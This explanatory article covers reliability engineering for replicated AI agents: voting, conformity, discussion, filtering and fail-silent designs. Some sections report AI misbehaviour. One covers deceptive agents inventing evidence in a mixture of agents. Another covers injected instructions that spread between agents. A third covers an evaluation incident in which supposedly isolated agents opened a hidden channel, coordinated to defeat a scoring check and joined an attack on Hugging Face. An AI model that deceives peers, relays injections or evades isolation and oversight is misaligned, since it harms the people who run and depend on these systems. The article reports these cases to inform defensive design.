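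*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark, tested majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made their errors independently, their majority would be right 95% of the time.

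The benchmark's developers conclude that correlated errors make voting useless here, but their comparison puts voting at a disadvantage. The vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones, and the best model can be identified only with an answer key. Someone without a key might have picked a model that did worse than the vote. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which the developers take as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

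Two other studies found similar limits, according to He and Yu. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling models on questions of truthfulness may be no better than taking a single answer and may amplify misconceptions that the models share. Turkmen and colleagues found that the gains from majority voting level off earlier than they would if errors were independent.

Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. On a mathematics problem, seven copies might answer 13, 13, 13, 17, 11, 9 and 21. The correct answer, 13, gets the most votes even though four copies are wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling* uses this effect to explain why voting can succeed on open-ended reasoning despite strong correlation. Liu's comparison of models from different developers fits this pattern, since the models sometimes all gave the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions but never on competition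 mathematics. As more samples from a single model vote, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

Averaging models' estimates can also help. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which 12 language models estimated the probabilities of future events. The median of their estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy from the forecasts of 925 people. But with only 31 questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

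### Do better models agree more in their errors?

More accurate models more often give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues estimated this effect with a regression that controlled for developer and, where known, other features such as architecture. On Helm, two models of average accuracy gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The estimate was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the increase was about five points.

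*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option. Kim and colleagues describe the two results as complementary.

Part of the increase may come from the questions. Good models answer the easy ones correctly, so their joint errors come mostly from questions with a tempting wrong option. Mistakes in an answer key have a similar effect. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only where the key was wrong, and they would give the same answer each time.

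Better models may still share fewer errors in total. Suppose two older models both get the same 20% of questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer to half of those, or 10% of all questions. Two newer models might both get only 6% wrong and give the same wrong answer to three-quarters of those, or 4.5% of all questions. Replacing the older pair with the newer one would more than halve the shared errors. However, comparing the newer models' answers would expose only a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, down from half with the older pair.

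Shared errors also make a model less reliable at checking another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This effect was especially large for models from the same developer as the grader. The grader also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake itself.

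### What different models, prompts and tools add

Using models from different companies reduces matching errors only modestly. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the errors of two models from the same company matched only 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added a further 8 points on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the average match rates of 60% on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. They are also averages, and the unexpected match between the Google and Writer models is a reason to measure the specific pair being used.

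The evidence on prompts is less direct. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which one model's programs were less varied than its training code, and changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix this. But the study measured variety, and a group of replicas could write similar programs without making many of the same mistakes.

An older experiment suggests that rewording a request will help with some mistakes but not others. Littlewood and colleagues report that Ammann and Knight took programs from the 1986 experiment and gave them slightly altered versions of inputs on which they had failed. The probability of failing again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. A refund copy that failed because of an unusual phrase might succeed with a reworded request, while one that misapplies the 30-day rule would probably fail again.

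Identical programs can also avoid failing together when their circumstances differ slightly. In records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, pairs of machines running the same software survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures required a particular internal state that did not occur on both machines at once.

Designers can also choose differences deliberately. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to two development methods, A and B, with separate difficulty functions. The probability that both versions fail becomes

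E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the shop, one copy might read the customer's letter while another works only from carrier and warehouse records. A misleading letter would affect the first copy, while a missing scan would affect the second. If both also read the same misprinted refund policy, the covariance could still be positive.

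Such differences have drawbacks. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320 family. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams writing each version apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch errors in the requirements, which every version would otherwise share.

### When a milder failure assumption is worth making

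Any replica count depends on its assumption coverage, the probability that a failing component fails in the assumed way. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) restates a calculation from 1992, when Powell introduced the concept of assumption coverage. To tolerate one failure, a system that assumes units fail by crashing needs two units, while one that allows arbitrary failures needs four.

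Each unit lasts five years on average, and the system must work for ten hours. A unit therefore fails during the mission with probability x ≈ 10/43,800, or about 0.00023. Let p be the coverage of the crash assumption, meaning the probability that a unit that fails does so by crashing. The two-unit system fails if either unit fails without crashing or if both units fail, and the probability that it fails is about 2x(1 − p) + x². The four-unit system fails if at least two units fail, with a probability of about 6x².

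| Share of failures that are crashes | System failures per 10 million missions, two units | System failures per 10 million missions, four units |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46 | 3.1 |
| 99.9% | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 99.99% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Two units are more dependable than four if more than about 99.94% of failures are crashes. A weaker assumption about failures always holds at least as often as a stronger one, but Powell points out that it doesn't always make the system more dependable. The four-unit system has twice as many units that can fail, and it fails six times as often when both systems' assumptions always hold.

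AI agents fall far short of that coverage. In the MAESTRO tests, agents reported an error in only about a quarter of their failures.

The calculation also assumes that units fail independently. If 1% of each unit's failures had a cause that made all the units fail at once, such failures would occur in about 23 of every 10 million missions. That is several times the four-unit system's total in the table, and adding units would not reduce that number. Powell lists the limit on the number of failed units as a separate assumption, and it may be the harder one to justify for AI replicas.

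### Calibration on past cases

He and Yu propose estimating such limits from data. Their budget e is the limit on how many honest copies wrongly approve the same invalid request. They set the voting threshold using the upper end of the confidence interval for e rather than the estimate itself.

Suppose the shop has 200 past requests that it knows to be invalid, and it runs its seven copies on all of them. It will accept a value of e if the number of copies that wrongly approve a request exceeds e on at most 5% of invalid requests. More than two copies wrongly approve 8 of the 200 requests, or 4%, but with so few cases the true share could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence, so e = 2 is too low. More than three copies wrongly approve 3 of the requests, which gives an upper limit of about 4%, so the shop should use e = 3.

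The copies have to vote on the same requests so that the shop can see which mistakes coincide. The shop also needs correct labels. If people at the shop make the same mistake about a clause as the models, they will label some invalid requests as valid, and the estimate of e will be too low.

Demonstrating a very low error rate takes far more test cases. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 representative requests without failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails on at most one in 1,000. Showing that it fails on at most one in 10,000 takes 46,000 requests, a test that engineers completed for the safety software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. They also recommend treating a changed program as a new one.

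That advice is hard to follow when models change every few months. He and Yu would trust an estimate for 30 days, in which time a shop with 1,000 refunds a day would handle 30,000. Even if the shop checked them all and found no errors, it could claim only that fewer than about one in 6,500 decisions are wrong.

Multiplying the error rates of several replicas gives a much lower combined rate, but this assumes that the replicas fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail. A team would need about as many tests to show that two versions fail together less than once in a billion uses as to show that a single program fails that rarely.

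### Injecting faults

Rare failures can take a long time to occur, so engineers also cause faults deliberately and observe whether the system handles them. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) sets out a method for using these tests to estimate coverage, the probability that a system handles a fault when one occurs. The method combines the test results with a model of how often faults occur, because the tests alone do not measure that.

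Suppose the shop's system handles 99% of injected malformed replies but only 40% of injected errors in shared documents. The share of real faults it handles will then depend on how common each kind is. If nine in ten are malformed replies and the rest are errors in shared documents, it will handle about 93% of them. If the two kinds are equally common, it will handle about 70%.

Several experiments on groups of agents, including those by Anand and Pappas and by Lee and colleagues, are fault injections in this sense, because the researchers deliberately added agents that behaved badly. Such experiments can quickly expose a weak protocol, but they don't show how often real agents would fail in these ways. A protocol that passes may also still fail against an attack the researchers didn't try.

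Where a fault is injected matters as much as its type. Putting the misprinted 60-day policy into copy B alone tests only whether A and C can outvote B. To test for common-mode failures, the shop has to inject faults into what its copies share, such as the policy file, the order database, the standing instructions and the model.

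## Does communication between replicas spread failures?

Communication can spread failures between AI replicas. A replica that answers correctly alone often changes its answer after reading a wrong one, so messages can produce more faulty replicas than the system was designed to tolerate. The simplest protection is to have the replicas answer separately and then vote. In most tests, this is about as accurate as voting after a discussion, or more accurate. Discussion helps mainly when the replicas have different information or can check each other's reasoning.

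### How one wrong copy becomes two

In a classical protocol, a harmful message can't make a correct component faulty, because a fixed program determines how the component responds. A language model has no fixed response to a message, so a correct copy can become faulty during the run by adopting a persuasive wrong answer it reads, which increases the number of faulty copies.

Suppose the shop's trusted voter counts replies from three copies, enough to tolerate one wrong reply, and B wrongly approves the return on day 45. If A and C work alone and refuse it, the shop keeps its money. If they read B's approval first and one of them switches to approving the return, the voter receives two approvals and the shop pays.

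*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured how often models give in like this. Each of 23 open-weight models answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to their peers' wrong one.

| What the model read | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
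|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

B's mistake alone would never have changed the result, but if A and C each read only B's reply, and each gave in 11.2% of the time independently, at least one of them would give in 21% of the time.

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo also looked separately at the answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. The rate for individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. More accurate models changed their answers less often, but model size made no difference in the range from 14 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies, which *CONCAT* (2026) summarises, had found that larger models conform less.

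The sender's identity also affects whether a model adopts a wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. When the peers were unlabeled, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another. Even with meaningless labels, a model assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

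The model did worse when a correct peer from the other group contradicted a wrong majority from the model's own group, following the majority 21.4% of the time. Suppose a shop adds a copy from a second supplier to correct two copies from the first. If the messages have labels naming the supplier, the correct objection may strengthen the mistake, so the shop would do better to remove them. Asking the models to reason before answering also helped, lowering the rate without labels to 6.7% and removing most of the group effects.

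Conformity also undermines the shop's calibration. The shop estimated e, the limit on shared wrong approvals, from copies that ran separately. If the copies read one another's answers when deployed, the shop has to measure e again under those conditions.

### Voting before or after discussion

Many systems let agents discuss a question before they vote, in the hope that they will correct each other. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effects of discussion and voting. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks. In one condition, code took the most common first answer as the group's answer. In the others, the copies read each other's answers and revised their own before the vote. The table gives average accuracy for each condition, with two rounds of discussion in those that included it.

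| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Discussion, each copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion, each copy reads only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Discussion through one central copy | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

More rounds mostly lowered accuracy. However, Qwen's average depends heavily on one benchmark of simple arithmetic, where the vote on first answers scored 99% and all-to-all discussion scored 76%. Without that benchmark, both methods would average about 73%. The vote's advantage was more even across benchmarks for Llama, where it beat all-to-all discussion on five of the seven. Choi and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the benchmarks, and the two methods scored within a percentage point of each other.

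They explain the weak effect of discussion with a model of how copies update their beliefs. Each copy's belief is like a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. Answering is like drawing a ball from the bag. After reading the group's answers, the copy adds one ball for each answer, including its own.

Let S be the number of balls in the bag, p the share that stand for the correct answer, and m the number of answers the copy reads. If c of those answers are correct, its new belief in the correct answer is (Sp + c)/(S + m). Suppose the copies it reads have the same average belief p. The expected value of c is then mp, and the expected new belief is

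(Sp + mp)/(S + m) = p.

Belief in the correct answer therefore stays the same on average, however many rounds the copies talk. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale.

For example, suppose five refund copies each start with three balls for "refuse", the correct answer, and two for "approve", so each has a belief of 0.6 in "refuse". If four copies happen to answer "refuse", every copy's belief rises to 0.7 (7 of 10 balls). If only two do, it falls to 0.5 (5 of 10). Discussion therefore amplifies chance variation in the first-round answers, whether it favors the correct answer or the wrong one.

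Because of that amplification, discussion before a vote can make the vote less accurate. The majority of the five independent first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, the copies' answers all depend on the same first round, and the majority is right 66.7% of the time. If discussion continued until all five copies always gave the same answer, and the average belief stayed at 0.6, the group would be right 60% of the time, the same as one copy.

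In the model, each copy counts answers but cannot judge the reasons for them. The model also can't easily account for the arithmetic results. After three rounds of discussion, Qwen's group scored 67%, well below the 81% that one copy scored alone. A neutral process would not cause that drop, so something in the discussion made the answers worse.

### When discussion helps

Discussion raises the copies' average accuracy if it corrects more answers than it corrupts. Let a be the share of copies that are right at first, r the chance that a wrong copy becomes right, and w the chance that a right copy becomes wrong. Accuracy improves only if

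(1 − a)r > aw.

If 80% of copies start with the right answer, discussion raises accuracy only if wrong copies are more than four times as likely to switch to the right answer as right copies are to switch to a wrong one. For example, if discussion corrects 40% of wrong copies and corrupts 10% of right ones, accuracy stays at 80%. The required ratio rises with initial accuracy, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. To be worth using, discussion must also beat a vote on the copies' first answers, which is harder than beating a single copy.

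To test how much a bias toward correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues prevented any copy that had reached the right answer from changing it. Qwen's average rose above 80%. This method requires an answer key, so they also tried rules that don't, such as letting a copy keep its answer whenever it matched the previous majority. That raised the average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

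Other theoretical work is more favourable to discussion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat the initial majority under certain conditions. The two results rest on different assumptions. The martingale result assumes symmetry, meaning that each copy's belief matches the average of those it reads. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), discussion raises belief in the right answer on average, rather than leaving it unchanged, if the copies give more weight to confident answers and confidence tracks correctness. More varied first answers also help, but they do so by making the group more likely to start with a right answer.

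Choi and colleagues extend their argument to mixed groups and find that a collective measure of belief still stays constant on average, so unequal abilities alone are not enough. Correct answers must also carry more influence than wrong ones. That influence is fragile when it depends on agents' self-reported confidence, since one dishonest agent could overturn the confidence-weighted votes.

Peer influence is safer when the receiving model can work out the answer itself. Hussain and Nielbo also tested whether models accept a correct answer from their peers after first answering wrongly. Five kinds of instruction made models more resistant to wrong peers but also less open to right ones. With the strongest published method, which asks a model to reflect before it settles on an answer, models on MMLU kept their correct answers 7.9 percentage points more often but accepted useful corrections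 15.3 points less often. Asking for step-by-step reasoning avoided this trade-off on MMLU subjects where the models could derive the answer, improving resistance by 7.2 points and openness by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, where they often couldn't derive it, step-by-step reasoning had the same trade-off as the other methods.

This fits the earlier mathematics example, in which an agent found its own mistake after reading the others' reasoning. But an agent cannot work out by reasoning whether a customer's parcel arrived on the 3rd or the 5th, so on such questions it can only believe its peers or ignore them.

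Choi and colleagues found that discussion did slightly better than voting on medical questions when they gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. All-to-all discussion scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. On school mathematics with a similar mix of roles, voting scored 93.7% and discussion scored 80.3%.

### One deceptive agent

Agents have to communicate when none of them has all the information, which is also when a deceptive agent can do the most damage. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested this in a mixture of agents, where three models write responses, three more read those and write new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, reads the second set and gives the answer.

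On 805 general questions, the mixture beat a reference model's answers 49.2% of the time, after adjustment for answer length. When one agent in the second layer argued for false conclusions, the rate fell to 37.9%. The aggregator alone scored 38.1%, so one agent out of seven cancelled the whole benefit of the other five.

In a second experiment, the agents answered 500 hard questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passages and had to rely on the other agents. When each of the other agents had only an excerpt, the mixture answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.9% for the aggregator without help. One deceptive agent reduced the mixture's accuracy to 44.3%.

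That is the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. It was severe because the aggregator had no evidence of its own and the deceptive agent ignored what the honest agents had written. The honest agents had also been given the correct answers, so the 92.8% measures how well they passed on hints more than how well they read. With full passages and a different aggregator, one deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%.

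An honest mistake did much less damage than deception. Wolf and colleagues also gave one agent a wrong answer and let it argue for that answer in good faith. Accuracy fell by only one point, to 96.4%. Unlike this agent, the deceptive one also attacked the correct answer and could invent evidence.

When Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive agent's text in the split-passage tests, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, even though the aggregator then lacked part of the passage. An omission failure therefore reduced accuracy far less than a deceptive message did, which is an empirical reason to want to turn deceptive messages into omissions.

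They also tried filters that need no answer key. The one that worked best on the passages converts each second-layer response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the responses into two clusters, and discards the smaller cluster. It raised accuracy on the passages from 44% to 82% and restored the full win rate on the general questions. When one of three responses comes from a deceiver, that response usually falls in the smaller cluster, but if two of the three came from deceivers that agreed, the filter would discard the honest response.

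### Instructions that spread

A message can also carry an instruction. If a delivery note contains an injected instruction to approve a payment and repeat the instruction to the other agents, a refund agent that follows it can compromise copies that never read the note. Researchers had demonstrated such self-copying prompts in test systems by 2024.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers up to April 2026 and describes how, in business systems too, a single compromised agent can exploit the trust between agents to spread malicious intent until it controls the whole network. There is little research on slower attacks. Attacks on coordination, tool suppliers and governance that act across sessions, or without one identifiable trigger, make up only 9 of the survey's 144 classified entries, although Chu counts them among the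 most severe.

Whether an instruction spreads depends largely on how many agents read each compromised agent's messages and how often a reader obeys the instruction and passes it on. If three agents read each message and half of them obey, each compromised agent compromises 1.5 more on average, and the instruction spreads until no agents are left to compromise. If only one in six obeys, each compromises 0.5 more on average, and the chain usually dies out. A designer can reduce either the number of readers or the fraction that obey.

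### Limiting what copies read

The first precaution is to collect every answer before revealing any. The shop's voter can hold the replies until all three have arrived or the deadline has passed. If there is no trusted voter, each copy can send a cryptographic fingerprint of its answer combined with a secret random number, then publish the answer and the number once all the fingerprints are in. Without the random number, and with only two possible answers, anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

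The vote must then count those first answers, because many models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment switched when they could answer again, even though all of them had first answered alone. If the shop also wants a discussion, it can take a separate vote on the revised answers and send a case to a person when the two votes differ.

A second precaution is to restrict messages to short typed fields. If copies can exchange only "approve" or "refuse" and an amount, an attacker has no room to insert an instruction. But the restriction does little to prevent conformity. Four peers who stated a wrong answer without a reason overturned 22.8% of correct answers on MMLU, and adding a one-line reason raised this only to 24.9%. Typed fields also remove the reasoning a copy would need to find its own mistake.

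Their main benefit may be that code can combine them. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 news claims as true or false. Each agent i gave a label y, which was 0 for true and 1 for false, and a confidence p. Code then combined them with the labels and confidences of its neighbours j:

score = [αpᵢyᵢ + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αpᵢ + (1 − α)Σpⱼ].

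An agent's new label is "false" if its score is 0.5 or more. The number α sets the weight of the agent's own answer. With α = 0.75, an agent that says "true" with a confidence of 0.8 keeps its label when two neighbours each say "false" with a confidence of 0.9, because the score is 0.43. A third such neighbour raises the score to 0.53, which changes the label.

With this setting and all seven agents connected, the three models tested reached accuracies of 78%, 85% and 83%. When agents updated only from their neighbours' text, the accuracies were 74%, 76% and 75%. Standard errors were as high as nine points, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but the coded rule did better for every model and layout. The rule still relies on agents reporting their confidence honestly.

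The communication layout determines which agents a mistake can reach. In a star, every agent reports to one hub. If the hub is a language model and sends its answer back to the others, a fault there can mislead the whole group. This layout did worst in Choi and colleagues' tests, where its average was below that of a single copy for both models. Han and colleagues' star did much better. Its hub was right on 80% to 82% of claims when code combined the reports, and on 69% to 71% when it relied on text. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a star needs a program at its centre. The shop's original voter is such a program, and it sends nothing back to the agents.

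In an all-to-all layout, no single agent controls what the others read, but a wrong answer can reach everyone in one step. When Han and colleagues raised the number of neighbours per agent from two to six, groups of GPT-4o agents agreed after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. They warn that dense connections can lead a group to settle quickly and confidently on a wrong answer. Accuracy did not fall in their tests, so the warning applies to cases where the early majority is wrong.

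### When isolation fails

In the strictest layout, no copy can read another's output, but this protects the vote only if the isolation works. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep fully isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

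Not all of this was contagion, because many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and so had the same reason to look for a way to cheat before they communicated. Communication let them coordinate and reach milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One agent became a hub and handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

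The agents also spread a false belief that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. One agent passed the belief on to the agent that became the hub, and much of the later activity was an attempt to defeat the check.

Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that some agents objected to parts of the work on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place. In fault-tolerance terms, a refusal is an omission, and the group tolerated omissions as a replicated system should, so its redundancy protected the attack. Agents also faced pressure to conform. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently gave in and ran an experiment that would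 make its own task fail.

The counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because their data missed a small part of the communication. The incident also can't be used to estimate the rate at which failures spread among ordinary replicas, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and most of the agents it launched never joined the exchange. OpenAI says that communication between agents is not inherently a problem but can create risk.

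According to Engadget, people at OpenAI noticed agents communicating in May and closed the route they were using, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant.

The shop can call its three copies independent only if no copy can read what another writes, including in order notes and shared customer files. The shop can test this by having one copy write a harmless, unique phrase everywhere it can write, then searching the other copies' inputs for that phrase.

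## Can a wrong answer be turned into no answer?

A system can turn many wrong answers into no answer, but the available methods also withhold some right answers and let some wrong ones through. Withholding a wrong answer turns a value error into an omission error, which is easier to tolerate. Engineers call a component fail-silent if it delivers either a correct output or none. As with crashes, two fail-silent copies of the refund agent and a trusted voter would be enough to tolerate one failure.

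Designers can try to filter out wrong answers from outside the model, by comparing replies, voting on them or checking them with a program. They can also train the model itself to abstain when its confidence is low. Only trained abstention depends on the model's ability to detect its own errors.

### Comparing two replicas

The simplest outside method is to run two copies, A and B, separately on every request and release a decision only if their answers match. Schneider's fail-stop processor also compares two runs but halts after a mismatch, whereas the shop can withhold one decision and carry on with the next request.

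Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the errors are independent, and two wrong answers match 60% of the time, as they did on the Helm leaderboard. Both copies are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of requests. Both are wrong on 1%, and 60% of those wrong answers match, so the pair gives a wrong answer to 0.6% of requests. It gives no answer to the other 18.4%.

Copy A alone would have been wrong on 10% of requests, and the pair gives no answer in almost all of those cases. It also withholds A's right answer on 9% of requests, because B was wrong. So A alone would have been right on about half of the requests that get no answer.

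Shared errors weaken the method. The table adds the earlier example, in which 5% of requests mislead each copy 90% of the time, and an extreme case in which both copies get the same requests wrong. In both cases, each copy is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and when both are wrong, they still give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Arrangement | Right | Silent | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
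| One copy | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Pair with independent errors | 81% | 18.4% | 0.6% |
| Pair when 5% of requests mislead most copies | 84.4% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| Pair that errs on the same requests | 90% | 4% | 6% |

The shop can easily measure how often the pair is silent, but it can't tell when matching answers are wrong. As the agents share more of their errors, the silent share falls and the wrong share rises, so the pair seems to improve as it gets less safe. If "approve" and "refuse" are the only possible answers, any two wrong answers match, and the wrong share in the third row rises to 4.4%.

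The shop also has to be careful about retries. If it reruns both copies after each mismatch until they agree, every request gets an answer. But on a misleading request, the copies are about 49 times as likely to agree on a wrong answer as on a right one, so the retries end in a wrong answer 98% of the time. The share of wrong answers in the third row would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%. After a mismatch, the shop should use a different kind of check, such as a person or a program, because the same copies tend to repeat the error.

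Comparison also requires the second copy to work without seeing the first one's answer. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a model to solve a mathematics problem from scratch and then score a claimed answer as 1 if it matches its own. The prompt omits the derivation, but the model sees the claimed answer before it starts work. In the conformity experiments, wrong answers from peers swayed many models even without any reasoning attached, so it would be safer to let the model finish first and then compare the answers in code. A second prompt in the same system asks a model to examine the derivation and report the first incorrect step, which could expose a mistake that two solvers share.

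### Voting with rejection

A comparison pair stops at the first disagreement, but MAKER, a system from the company Cognizant, discards suspicious replies and collects more until one answer is far enough ahead. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a model that got 1% of moves wrong would probably fail within the first few hundred.

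MAKER gives every move to a separate model call:

1. Code sends the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. Code discards the reply if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
4. Code counts each remaining reply as a vote and accepts the first answer that leads every other by k votes. The accepted position becomes the input for the next move.

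To choose k, let p be the probability that one reply is right, s the number of steps, and t the desired probability of finishing without an error. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins a step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). All s steps must succeed, so the smallest sufficient lead is

k = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉,

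where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula requires p to be greater than one half.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong and the target is a 95% chance of a perfect run. The formula gives k = 2.4, which rounds up to a lead of three. The whole run would succeed about 35% of the time with a lead of two and 99.9% of the time with a lead of three. A task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four, because k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

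MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with k = 3. Most steps needed only three valid replies, though one took 18 rounds. This was a single run, but the result was measured, and one accepted mistake would have spoiled the solution.

Discarding replies prevented some errors from coinciding, which voting could not do. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When software repaired badly formatted replies and counted them instead of discarding them, more steps had wrong answers in both of their first two votes. A formatting error was often a sign that the model had become confused. Discarding these replies also removed many correct answers, but another call costs little.

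MAKER turns individual wrong replies into omissions, but the system as a whole never withholds an answer. If two answers are equally likely, one of them gains a lead of three votes after nine votes on average, and half the time the winner is wrong. If the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time and otherwise repeats one wrong answer, the wrong answer wins 93% of the time. With a limit on the number of votes, the system would return no answer in some of these cases, since contested steps tend to need more votes.

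The puzzle suits MAKER because its solution is a known procedure, which the team put in every prompt. Each position then has one correct next move, and code can compare replies exactly. The steps are all small and similar, and the team could compute the right answers in advance to estimate p. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, not whether they can devise a plan.

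In the shop, comparing two dates is a step of this kind, but choosing a remedy for the scratched table is not. Voting would also fail to catch an error in the supplied procedure, because every call would follow the same wrong instruction. The team reports promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also vote on how to divide the task, but leaves more open-ended planning to future work.

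### Measured and calculated reliability

Patel and colleagues, who treat model errors as crashes, make an even more ambitious reliability claim for their voting system, the Six Sigma Agent. They say it meets the "Six Sigma" manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities on invoices, customer support and contracts, with 14,700 times fewer errors than a single small model.

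The system divides a task into small actions and collects five answers to each from inexpensive models of different companies. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar answers, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, a language model chooses the one in that group that it judges most correct and complete. Otherwise, the system collects four more answers and tries again, up to a total of 13. At 13, it must choose from the largest group, however small, so like MAKER it cannot decline to answer.

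The defect rates, including the headline figure, are calculated with the binomial formula, according to an appendix. The calculation assumes that each answer is wrong 5% of the time and that errors are independent. For five answers, the formula gives a wrong majority 0.116% of the time. For 13, the paper gives 3.4 per million, but the formula gives about 1.0 per million. The table of results doesn't list how many actions the team tested. To support a rate of 3.4 per million at 95% confidence by testing alone, the team would have needed about 880,000 correct actions in a row.

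The voting rule also doesn't produce the calculated rate. Three matching answers out of five are exactly 60%, so under the rule they are accepted without further votes. When there are only two possible answers, five votes always include at least three that match, so the system would never go beyond five votes and its error rate would stay at 0.116%. In one of the paper's examples, a 3–2 split leads to more votes, which contradicts the published rule.

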